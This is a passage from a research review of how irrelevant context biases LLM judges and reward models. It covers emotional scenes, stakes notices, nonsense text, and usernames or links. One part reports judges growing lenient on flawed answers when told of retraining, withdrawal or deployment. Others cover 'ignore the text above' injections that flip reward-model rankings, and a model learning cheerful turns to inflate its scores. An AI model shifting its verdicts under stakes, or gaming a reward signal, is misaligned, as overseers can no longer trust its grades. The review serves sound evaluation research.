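where $p_S$ is the probability of choosing the zone with the injection and $p_U$ that of choosing the other. A mood that made both zones equally more or less attractive would leave $m$ unchanged. A judge that compares two answers has the same blind spot, so a test for incidental emotion also needs scores for single answers.

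### An angry scene and a card game

The experiment closest to a test of leakage is in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A model wrote a short imagined scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test. In each round, the player draws a card from one of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall.

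The main score was the number of cards from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. The emotional scenes had no significant average effect on this score across four small and mid-sized models and three ways of running them as agents. In some combinations of model and agent, anger made the model less sensitive to penalties or made it settle on a few decks too early.

The anger was incidental because the scene had nothing to do with the cards. The lack of an average effect is evidence against a large, general influence of mood, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Each configuration had only 18 runs, and with so many combinations, a few would show an effect of anger by chance.

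The game may also be an insensitive test. A player learns the result of every card, so after a few dozen rounds they have plenty of good evidence about the decks and little need to rely on anything else. A judge gets no feedback on its grades and often has only a vague rubric. People are most likely to rely on their mood for that kind of judgment.

Ho and colleagues checked that the scenes were emotional by asking the models to rate each scene's pleasantness and intensity. The ratings were mostly as expected. This shows the models could recognize the emotion in the text, but not that the emotion put them in any lasting state.

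### Telling the judge what is at stake

An evaluator can also add emotional weight by telling the judge what its verdict will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 fixed responses from three benchmarks and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response four times. The system prompt contained either no extra information or one of three notices:

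- Models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- Models with consistently low safety scores would go out of service permanently.
- Models with consistently high safety scores would go out to millions of users.

The responses included good answers, refusals, subtly flawed answers and openly harmful "jailbroken" ones. The notices contain no information about whether a particular response is safe, so they are irrelevant context.

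The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues emphasize came from DeepSeek-R1-32B on the flawed answers from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The share it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% after the notice about millions of users. Part of this drop is probably due to chance because it is the largest of many shifts, particularly since this judge sampled its output. The table averages the detailed results over the judges and notices. The last column omits DeepSeek-R1 because its results there cover at most 13 of the 80 responses of each type.

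| Change in share labelled unsafe (points) | HarmBench | WildGuard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Flawed answers | −5.9 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| Jailbroken answers | −2.2 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Refusals | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.9 |

The notices made judges more lenient toward flawed answers, whose correct label was least clear. The effect was much weaker on WildGuard. On MT-Bench, which has ordinary questions, the judges instead became stricter about refusals.

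Gupta and colleagues also report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and notice across HarmBench and WildGuard, but the averages in their detailed results are smaller, from −0.3 to −2.6. Of the 72 shifts on these two benchmarks, 46 were toward leniency, 10 were zero and 16 were toward strictness. The overall shift toward leniency is probably real, but their significance test overstates its certainty because it counts zeros as lenient and treats all 72 shifts as independent, although each baseline was used for three of them.

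A careful judge might change its threshold when the costs of mistakes change. Suppose a response has probability $p$ of being harmful, a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a missed harm costs $c_M$. To keep the expected cost down, the judge should label the response unsafe when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

If a false alarm and a missed flaw are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm could get a good model withdrawn, $c_F$ rises. Doubling it raises the threshold to 0.67, so more flawed answers would pass. Deployment to millions of users raises $c_M$ instead, which lowers the threshold, so the judge should become stricter.

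The judges' labels didn't follow this logic. On HarmBench, the average share labelled unsafe fell by 3.2 points with the threat of retraining, 2.0 with permanent withdrawal and 2.8 with deployment to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a tendency to avoid conflict that the models learned in training.

Any official-looking notice might have this effect, regardless of the stakes it describes. All three notices opened with the same capitalized announcement of important context, and the baseline had no notice. Comparing them with a notice that has the same opening but neutral content, such as where the results are stored, would show whether the stakes mattered.

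Gupta and colleagues also ran a keyword search for mentions of the stakes in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They found none in 4,560 judgments with a notice, so they conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this kind of influence.

That zero is hard to believe. The keywords included "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests, with or without a notice about stakes. The search may not have processed the reasoning text correctly. Someone should check that it can find these words before treating their absence as evidence of a hidden influence.

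### The experiment that is missing

To test for emotional leakage directly, an experimenter would put an emotional exchange about another subject in an earlier turn and then ask the judge to grade a fixed answer. No published study appears to have done this as of early December 2026.

| Experiment | Where the emotion came in | What it was about | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues | Inside the answer | The answer's own content | Compare answers |
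| Saim and Jiang | Inside the description of the act | The act | Rate the act |
| Zhao and colleagues | Just before the question | Usually the assistant or the question | Answer the question |
| Tak and colleagues | In the prompt or the activations | Nothing in the task | Choose gambles, judge cases |
| Berg and Kaiser | In activations during earlier turns | One of the options | Choose an option |
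| Ho and colleagues | Earlier in the conversation | An unrelated scene | Play a card game |
| Gupta and colleagues | In the system prompt | The future of the evaluated model | Label answers safe or unsafe |

The most closely related results are mixed. The experiments with the card game and the short emotional sentences suggest little or no average effect, but they measured winnings and correct answers, not grades. Moral judgments in *Sparks of Rationality* became harsher, but mainly in one small model and after a much stronger manipulation than a user's complaint. An angry remark about a landlord could plausibly lower an essay's grade, raise it or leave it unchanged.

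## Neutral unrelated text, and studies that found little effect

An angry remark about a landlord might change an essay's grade because it is angry or just because it adds text to the prompt. Experimenters therefore need to compare it with something like a bus timetable of the same length. If the timetable changes the grade just as often, the anger isn't responsible. Emotionally neutral text that contains no verdicts seems to move averages only a little, but it can still change individual answers.

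### Fifty factual questions before a code review

In Temkit's main experiment, judges' verdicts shifted even after histories with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". Those histories still consisted of judgments, so Temkit also replaced the earlier turns with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then judged the same 21 pieces of code, ten times each.

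The table gives the average shifts from a fresh context as sizes only, because Temkit's definition and interpretation of the sign conflict.

| | After 50 evenly split verdicts | After 50 factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Nano's 0.05 is not statistically significant, but 21 items are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Going by the reported effect size, the 95% interval extends to about 0.13. Llama's interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.30, so factual questions alone changed the verdicts for this model.

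The earlier judgments added about the same amount in both models, 0.25 for Nano and 0.27 for Llama. Temkit attributes this mostly to the polarity of the history, but an evenly split history has no prevailing polarity. The factual questions also covered different subjects from the code reviews, were probably much shorter, and didn't have "yes" or "no" as answers. The extra 0.25 could come from any of these differences, not only from the verdicts.

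Other judges may react less to neutral text. Nano and Llama had the largest effects of the 12 models in the main experiment, and code review had the most flips of any area.

### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang and colleagues placed pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju", before exam questions. Unlike factual questions, pseudo-words have no meaning or question-and-answer format. The researchers made ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each. The models answered each question 20 times without any added text and twice after each of the ten texts.

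The models were answering questions rather than judging, so a flip here means that an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models acting as judges.

For question $i$, let $s_{i0}$ be the probability of a correct answer without added text and $s_{ij}$ the probability after text $j$. With $M$ texts, the average change for that question is

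$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

The change in overall accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by taking absolute values first. They call the result instability:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

They also report the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

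Instability understates the effect a single text can have, because $\Delta_i$ averages over the ten texts before the absolute value is taken. A question that the model answers better after some texts and worse after others can therefore count as perfectly stable.

Chance has the opposite effect. Two sets of 20 answers will usually differ a little even if the added text does nothing, and taking absolute values counts every such difference as instability. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers given without added text and calculating the same measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the raw results. For GPT-5.5 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 percentage points of raw instability.

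The subtraction probably removes slightly too much, because noise and real changes sometimes cancel. To check the result for the worst-affected tenth of questions, the researchers used half of the answers to find those questions and the other half to measure the drop. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this gave a drop of 12.0 points, compared with 10.0 by subtraction.

The table shows some of the corrected results in percentage points. GPQA is another multiple-choice benchmark, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

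| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, SimpleQA | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of an average that hides changes. Its average accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed the same, but it lost almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and offset this with gains on other questions. The last row has the highest instability in the study, but there the average does show a change, a gain of 8.5 points.

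The nonsense text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. The changes were somewhat larger on questions a model was unsure of, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the nonsense would help or hurt.

Even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers, though for GPT-5.4 the questions affected by ten tokens overlapped little with those affected by 10,000. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

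Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with more natural material, including random web pages and 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark along with the model's answers. The earlier questions caused the most instability on both benchmarks tested. This fits Temkit's control, where earlier code reviews had a larger effect than trivia. Unrelated text seems to have a larger effect when it resembles the task that follows.

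### Ten flips and an unchanged average

Averages can also hide changes in a judge's individual verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 answers, 60 good and 40 bad, once in fresh contexts and once after a neutral text.

| Verdict in fresh context → after neutral text | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept → accept | 46 | 9 |
| Accept → reject | 4 | 1 |
| Reject → accept | 4 | 1 |
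| Reject → reject | 6 | 29 |

Both times, the judge accepts 60 answers, 50 good and 10 bad, and its accuracy is 80%. But ten verdicts flip, including four good answers that it accepts the first time and rejects the second. A larger sample with the same proportions would estimate the average shift more precisely, but the estimate would still be zero.

Whether ten flips exceed chance depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when the input stays the same, and this varies widely between judges. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open judges gave all the same verdicts on 100 pairs of answers when asked again. For them, ten flips would be strong evidence that the neutral text mattered. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts on average, although the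 same model won overall in every run. A judge with that disagreement rate would flip ten or more of 100 verdicts about one time in ten, even without any neutral text.

### Judges that seemed unaffected

As a control, Alloula and colleagues shuffled their explanations of slang and regional terms, so that a safety judge might receive the definition of a word that wasn't in the prompt it was assessing. The F1 scores of most of the 13 judges barely changed. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts the judge flags.

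The researchers conclude that judges are robust to irrelevant context, but F1 can't establish this because it can stay the same when verdicts change. In the example above, if rejected answers count as flagged and bad answers as unsafe, F1 would be 0.75 both before and after the ten flips. When the researchers compared individual verdicts, they found that judges changed some after correct explanations and some after shuffled ones. On one dataset, with 779 prompts in four languages, judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts, so they may have changed nearly 30%. Some of these changes would have occurred without any explanation, because the judges' output varied slightly between runs.

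The shuffled explanations aren't ideal as neutral text either. Some defined sexual slang, and a judge could reasonably assume that a definition placed after a prompt was related to it.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, counted every changed verdict, so their null result can't be due to changes in opposite directions cancelling out. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero. When the researchers sent the identical prompt again, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. When they instead asked the models in neutral terms to reconsider, none changed. If the 200 verdicts were independent, zero changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

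However, the judge had already given its verdict when it received the neutral request, so it could repeat what it had written. This may be why it was even more consistent than on an exact repetition. The same judges changed 49% of their verdicts when the follow-up argued for the other answer. The result for neutral requests is good evidence that a neutral follow-up does no harm, but it provides little evidence about small talk that comes before the first verdict.

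### An image that judges should ignore

The best evidence of hidden flips in judging comes from *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models that read both text and images. The models labelled 200 sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", using four labels from fully figurative to fully literal. Each sentence appeared alone, with an image of its intended meaning, or with an image of the opposite meaning. The models were told to ignore the image.

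| | No image | Matching image | Opposite image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed from no image | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Agreement with human majority | 54.4% | 53.7% | 54.7% |

About a fifth of the labels changed, but agreement with people shifted by no more than a percentage point. For comparison, the researchers made a small edit, keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it, and 11.6% of labels changed. The difference between the two rates is therefore 8 or 9 percentage points on average, but only about 2 points for GPT-5.2.

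The labels didn't follow the images' meanings. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went toward the meaning in the opposite image. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image matters and its content doesn't. That goes a little too far, because both images illustrated the phrase, and an unrelated image might have changed fewer labels. The judges always chose their most probable label, which removes most randomness, but the researchers didn't repeat identical runs to measure the rest.

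### What presence alone does

Neutral context seems to act mostly like noise. It changes some answers in each direction, and the changes largely cancel out. By contrast, accepting one item usually makes a model less likely to accept the next, and a verdict on a near-copy of an item makes the same verdict on that item more likely.

Noise can still shift an average if the judge starts out very strict or very lenient. Nano and Llama were very strict about Temkit's code items in fresh contexts (13% and 14% "yes"), so random flips would mostly turn "no" into "yes". Suppose neutral text replaced a share $x$ of Nano's verdicts with coin tosses. The rate of "yes" would then rise by

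$$x(0.5 - 0.13) = 0.37x.$$

Nano's shift of 0.05 would require $x$ to be about 14%, which is plausible. Llama's shift of 0.18 would require half of its verdicts to become 50/50 guesses. That seems too many, so the factual questions probably made Llama more lenient as well as less predictable. At the low end of Llama's interval, though, only a sixth of its verdicts would have to become guesses.

None of these experiments measured how often neutral text before an item flips a judge's verdict, compared with repeated runs of the same prompt. The size of the effect on judges is therefore a guess based on exam questions, pictures and two small models. If the pattern holds for judges, small talk in the prompt would have little effect on a comparison of two models that averages thousands of grades. The risk is greater when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a comment stays online.

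## Reward models: score levels and score margins

A reward model's score for a response means little on its own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score the same one-word answers. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to +16.6.

Developers compare reward model scores with each other or with a cut-off. Irrelevant context can distort these comparisons by raising or lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which changes the score level, or by changing the gap between two responses' scores, which is the score margin. The usual training method constrains the margin but not the level.

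### What preference training leaves open

To train a reward model on preference data, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the score, $x$ is everything before the response, including any small talk, and $\sigma$ is the function from Li and Ding's model that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

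Now suppose the model adds an amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to the prompt. This can be any function of the prompt, such as +0.6 after cheerful small talk and −0.6 after a complaint. It cancels out:

$$[r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The probability stays the same for every pair, so training on the preference data does not penalize $c(x)$, however large it is. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". The algebra shows only that training allows context to shift the score level, and experiments are needed to test whether this happens in a real model.

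Other kinds of training data do constrain the level. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that a model trained to predict human ratings is penalized if its scores for a prompt are too high or too low overall. Comparisons between responses to different prompts also help, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows them. If $A$ answers prompt $x_1$ and $B$ answers prompt $x_2$, the difference in their scores contains $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, which no longer cancels.

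Training a reward model on human ratings doesn't remove the effect of irrelevant context if that context influenced the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely a user is to give a reply a "love" reaction. If people give more of these reactions in pleasant conversations, the model should learn to give higher scores to replies in such conversations, regardless of their quality.

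### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores two answers, then scores them again with a cheerful exchange about the weekend added to the start of the conversation. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Margin | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exchange | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| With it, only the level moves | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| With it, the margin shrinks too | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 57% |

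In the second row, both scores rise by 0.6. The ranking and the preference stay the same, but if a developer keeps only answers that score at least 2.5, answer A now passes.

In the third row, answer B gains 1.1 points while A gains 0.6. A still scores higher, but the predicted probability that A is preferred falls to $\sigma(0.3) \approx 57\%$. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report how often the better response gets the higher score, and this measure would miss both changes.

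### Which uses suffer

| Use of the scores | Level rises, margin stays | Margin shrinks, ranking stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Keep every answer above a fixed score | More answers pass | Some answers may cross the cut-off |
| Keep the top 30% across many prompts | Favors prompts with the context | May change which answers get in |
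| Keep only pairs with a large margin | No effect | Discards more pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with per-prompt normalization | No effect | Weaker signal, or no effect |
| Reinforcement learning without it | Adds noise | Weaker signal |

Best-of-n selection generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so irrelevant context does not affect its choice as long as the ranking stays the same. Filtering by margin can be affected even then, because context that shrinks margins would make the filter discard good data. *WildReward* (2026) treats the margin as a measure of confidence and finds that keeping only pairs with a margin above 0.2 raises accuracy to 87% but removes about half the pairs.

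Fixed cut-offs are unreliable even without irrelevant context. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. For five of six reward models, the same cut-off kept 26–35% of the other half but 46–60% of a successor dataset. Some of the increase may be justified, since the datasets have different responses and raters.

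Subtracting each prompt's average score removes $c(x)$ entirely, but it can make the selection of responses worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They estimated each prompt's average from 12 separately generated responses, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of all the rated responses. Compared with selecting by raw scores, the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Raw scores gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33 and random selection would have given 2.83, so the model with the largest drop lost at least two thirds of its advantage over random selection.

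The level therefore contains information about which prompts received good answers. This was true even of the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, which lost 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.11 for the three trained on ratings. Subtracting the average would remove leakage, but it would also remove a lot of useful signal.

Training can also improve the score level directly. The researchers trained small models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two sizes, adding this target improved the selected responses by 0.12 points, but the model trained without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore favor the model that selected worse responses.

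### Shifts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the basic method, a level shift contributes this to the average update:

$$E_y\big[c(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = c(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0.$$

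The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt always sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Training can't make every response more likely at once, and a shift that changes all their scores equally has no effect on average. But each update uses only a few responses. If a trainer compares scores with the average of a batch that mixes prompts, a poor answer after cheerful small talk may score above that average and become more likely. These errors cancel across many updates, but they make training noisier.

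Per-prompt normalization avoids this. The trainer samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score, so $c(x)$ disappears. The two answers in the worked example then score ±0.4. If the margin between them shrinks to 0.3, they score ±0.15, which is a much weaker signal.

Some trainers also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is then ±1 in both cases, which cancels a proportional shrinkage of the margins. But dividing also magnifies trivial differences between near-identical responses, so *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) subtracted the average without dividing when training a judge model.

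The cancellation holds only if the model in training has no influence over $x$. In a long conversation, the model writes many of the earlier turns, which are part of $x$. If cheerful turns shifted the scores of later replies upward, and training rewarded the earlier turns for those scores, the model could learn to be cheerful to raise its scores.

### Empty phrases and text to ignore

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, looked at how easily added text changes rankings. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and altered it in 28 ways that should preserve the ranking. Five of the alterations add text with no useful content or text that the prompt says to ignore:

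- Twitter Handle adds a random username.
- Twitter URL adds a random link.
- StressTest adds five pointless phrases, such as "and true is true".
- Ignore Above places the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.
- Ignore Below places it after the prompt instead.

The table gives the change in ranking accuracy, in percentage points, for the seven models that output scores.

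| Reward model | Handle | URL | StressTest | Ignore Above | Ignore Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 3B | 0 | −1 | −3 | −28 | −9 |
| GRM 8B | −1 | 0 | −3 | −34 | −19 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −2 | −2 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| URM 8B | +2 | +3 | −5 | −43 | −29 |
| QRM 8B | +9 | +5 | +13 | −3 | +1 |
| InternLM2 20B | −1 | −1 | −2 | −9 | −6 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −1 | −1 | −5 | −15 | −15 |

Random usernames and links barely changed the accuracy of most models. StressTest lowered it slightly more, but it added pointless phrases to the responses as well as the prompt, so it doesn't test context alone. QRM 8B, which had the lowest initial accuracy at 71%, improved after all three changes. Its rise to 83% under StressTest is as concerning as a fall would have been, because irrelevant text shouldn't affect accuracy in either direction.

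Ignore Above and Ignore Below don't change either response, and their effects are much larger. URM 8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, which is below chance. If the model had only stopped using the question, its accuracy should have ended up near 50%, so it seems to have favored the worse response.

The drop may have occurred because the added text was the better response itself, which made that response look like a copy of something the user had said to ignore. Unrelated small talk doesn't resemble either response in this way. Repeating the test with a response to a different question would show how much of the drop comes from the match.

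Wu and colleagues also tested three language models that choose between two responses without scoring them. Their performance dropped by at most 1 point with the empty text and by 5 to 14 points with the text to ignore.

These figures cover only rankings. Wu and colleagues report that some alterations with little effect on accuracy changed the scores drastically, and warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable. Per-prompt normalization would protect against the part of the change that both responses share.

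### Usernames, links and lost confidence

Rankings can also stay the same while margins shrink. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measured this by calculating the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response before and after altering the text. They call this probability the model's confidence. They altered the prompt in five ways:

- Emphasis formats: quotation marks or other formatting around the instruction.
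- Punctuation habits: extra spaces around punctuation marks.
- Irrelevant username: a random Twitter name after the instruction.
- Irrelevant weblink: a random web address after the instruction.
- Character noise: typing errors.

The username and the weblink are the closest to irrelevant context because they add text without changing the original wording. The researchers report the change for each model as Cohen's $d$, using the standard deviation of the losses. A positive value means that confidence fell.

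They tested 26 models on ordinary chat prompts. The username significantly lowered confidence for 12 of them and the weblink for 13; 11 models were affected by both. The table shows a selection of the 26 models, with the matching accuracy changes for those that Wu and colleagues also tested.

| Reward model | Username, $d$ | Weblink, $d$ | Accuracy change with handle / URL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
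| OffsetBias 8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | – |
| FsfairX 8B | 0.50 | 0.47 | – |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.34 | 0.41 | – |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.27 | 0.25 | −1 / −1 |
| GRM 8B | 0.23 | 0.26 | −1 / 0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.21 | −2 / −2 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.11 | −1 / −1 |
| URM 8B | 0.05 | 0.01 | +2 / +3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −0.16 | −0.12 | – |

Confidence fell reliably for InternLM2 20B and GRM 8B, but there was almost no drop in accuracy, as in the third row of the worked example. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only approximate.

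Because $d$ depends on the spread of the losses, it doesn't show how many percentage points of confidence the models lost. The significance test also tested only for losses, so it could not flag a model like SOLAR, whose confidence rose. A test for leakage should detect changes in either direction, because a meaningless username shouldn't raise confidence either.

Confidence depends only on the margin, so this method can't detect level shifts. If the username had raised every score by 5 points, every value of $d$ would be zero.

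The models were much more robust on maths and code than on chat and safety. This resembles Schwarz's expectation that people rely on their mood mainly when they lack a clear standard. Changing the responses also did more harm than changing the prompts. Translating the responses gave a $d$ of 0.74 for OffsetBias 8B.

To test whether lost confidence matters in practice, Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train language models, once with ordinary text and once with altered text. The more sensitive a reward model was, the worse its language model did after training on altered text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But the alterations included changes to the responses, so the result doesn't isolate the harm from irrelevant details in the prompt. The researchers also chose five sensitive and five insensitive models, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

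### Positive words and the wording of the question

None of these additions had much emotional content. Christian and colleagues studied valence more directly, although they varied the response and the question instead of the earlier conversation. They had the ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

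They then looked up the words in two sentiment dictionaries, one of which rates words from −5 to +5. Positive words got higher scores. One small model's highest-scoring answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope". In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so they differed more between good and very good words than between bad and very bad ones.

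When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed and negative words scored higher. On average, the models now distinguished more sharply among negative words, but only five of the ten models did so individually.

A reward model should do most of this. "Love" is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing, and the word "worst" changes which answers are correct. In the terms used for emotions above, the valence was integral to the item. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found a similar dependence on the request. Their largest model picked the more pleasant of two situations 42% of the time when asked a generic question and 69% when asked for a pleasant one.

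The finding about steepness suggests that a positive or negative frame affects the margins between answers as well as their order. An unrelated cheerful turn might have a similar but smaller effect, widening the score margins between upbeat answers and narrowing those between gloomy ones. Christian and colleagues did not test this, because their frames were part of the question.

As with LLM judges, no published experiment appears to have varied the valence of unrelated earlier turns while keeping the scored response fixed. *Poolwise* comes closest. It rescored each response after swapping its prompt for a paraphrase, a generic instruction or a prompt from another conversation. Most of these swaps change what a good response would be, so a change in score is often justified. A test of leakage would keep the request and add something unrelated before it. The 0.6 points in the worked example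 therefore remain hypothetical.

### Training for invariance

Developers can also train a reward model to resist irrelevant changes. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response $y$ in a set of rated responses, and trained a reward model to minimize

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\tilde{y}$ the paraphrase. The first term keeps the score close to the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls how strict the penalty is.

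The table shows ranking accuracy on the original benchmark and on the altered versions.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy on altered text from 15.3 points to 7.9. About 3 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy on the original text, and the rest from higher accuracy on the altered text. The smaller drop on safety is misleading because accuracy fell on both the original and the altered text. Accuracy on altered text rose in the other three categories, even though the model was trained only on paraphrases. A stronger penalty also made the model more resistant to Ignore Above.

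Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines two kinds of artificial training pairs. For one kind, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the other, the researchers attach two answers to a question that neither of them addresses and label the pair a tie. With $\Delta$ as the margin between the two answers, the loss for a tie is

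$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 0.77 when the margin is 0.8. The tie label therefore discourages the model from scoring one irrelevant answer above another just because it is longer or more confidently phrased.

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 79.1% to 85.5%. In a related setup that compares two answers directly, it beat an earlier robust training method on 21 of 23 altered versions from reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues recreated these versions because the originals were not public.

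Crome doesn't solve context leakage, though. Its tied pairs train the model to ignore superficial differences between two answers, while leakage is a difference in how the model scores the same answer in two conversations. Crome's loss also depends only on margins, so any $c(x)$ cancels, as in ordinary preference training.

The penalty that Wu and colleagues used would be easier to adapt, because it compares the scores themselves. With $k$ for the irrelevant context, a developer could add

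$$\alpha\big(r(k,x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

to the loss. If this penalty were zero for every response, the context could change neither the level nor the margins. It might not be easy to get there. In preliminary tests, paraphrasing the prompts worked less well than paraphrasing the responses, and context is part of the prompt.

A strict penalty could also teach the model to ignore all earlier turns, even relevant ones such as a request to keep answers under 100 words. To prevent this, the training data would need to include conversations in which an earlier turn should change the score, just as Srivastava and colleagues balanced their ties with pairs in which one answer was better.

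## When naming the source removes the bias

An evaluator who rents a judge model from another company can't retrain it, but can add a sentence to the prompt. The sentence might be a source cue, such as "the user is angry about a landlord", or an instruction to disregard the earlier conversation. In people, such sentences sometimes remove a bias, but they can also leave most of it or produce the opposite bias. The closest tests on LLM judges mix source cues with instructions, and their results are just as inconsistent.

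### What correction requires

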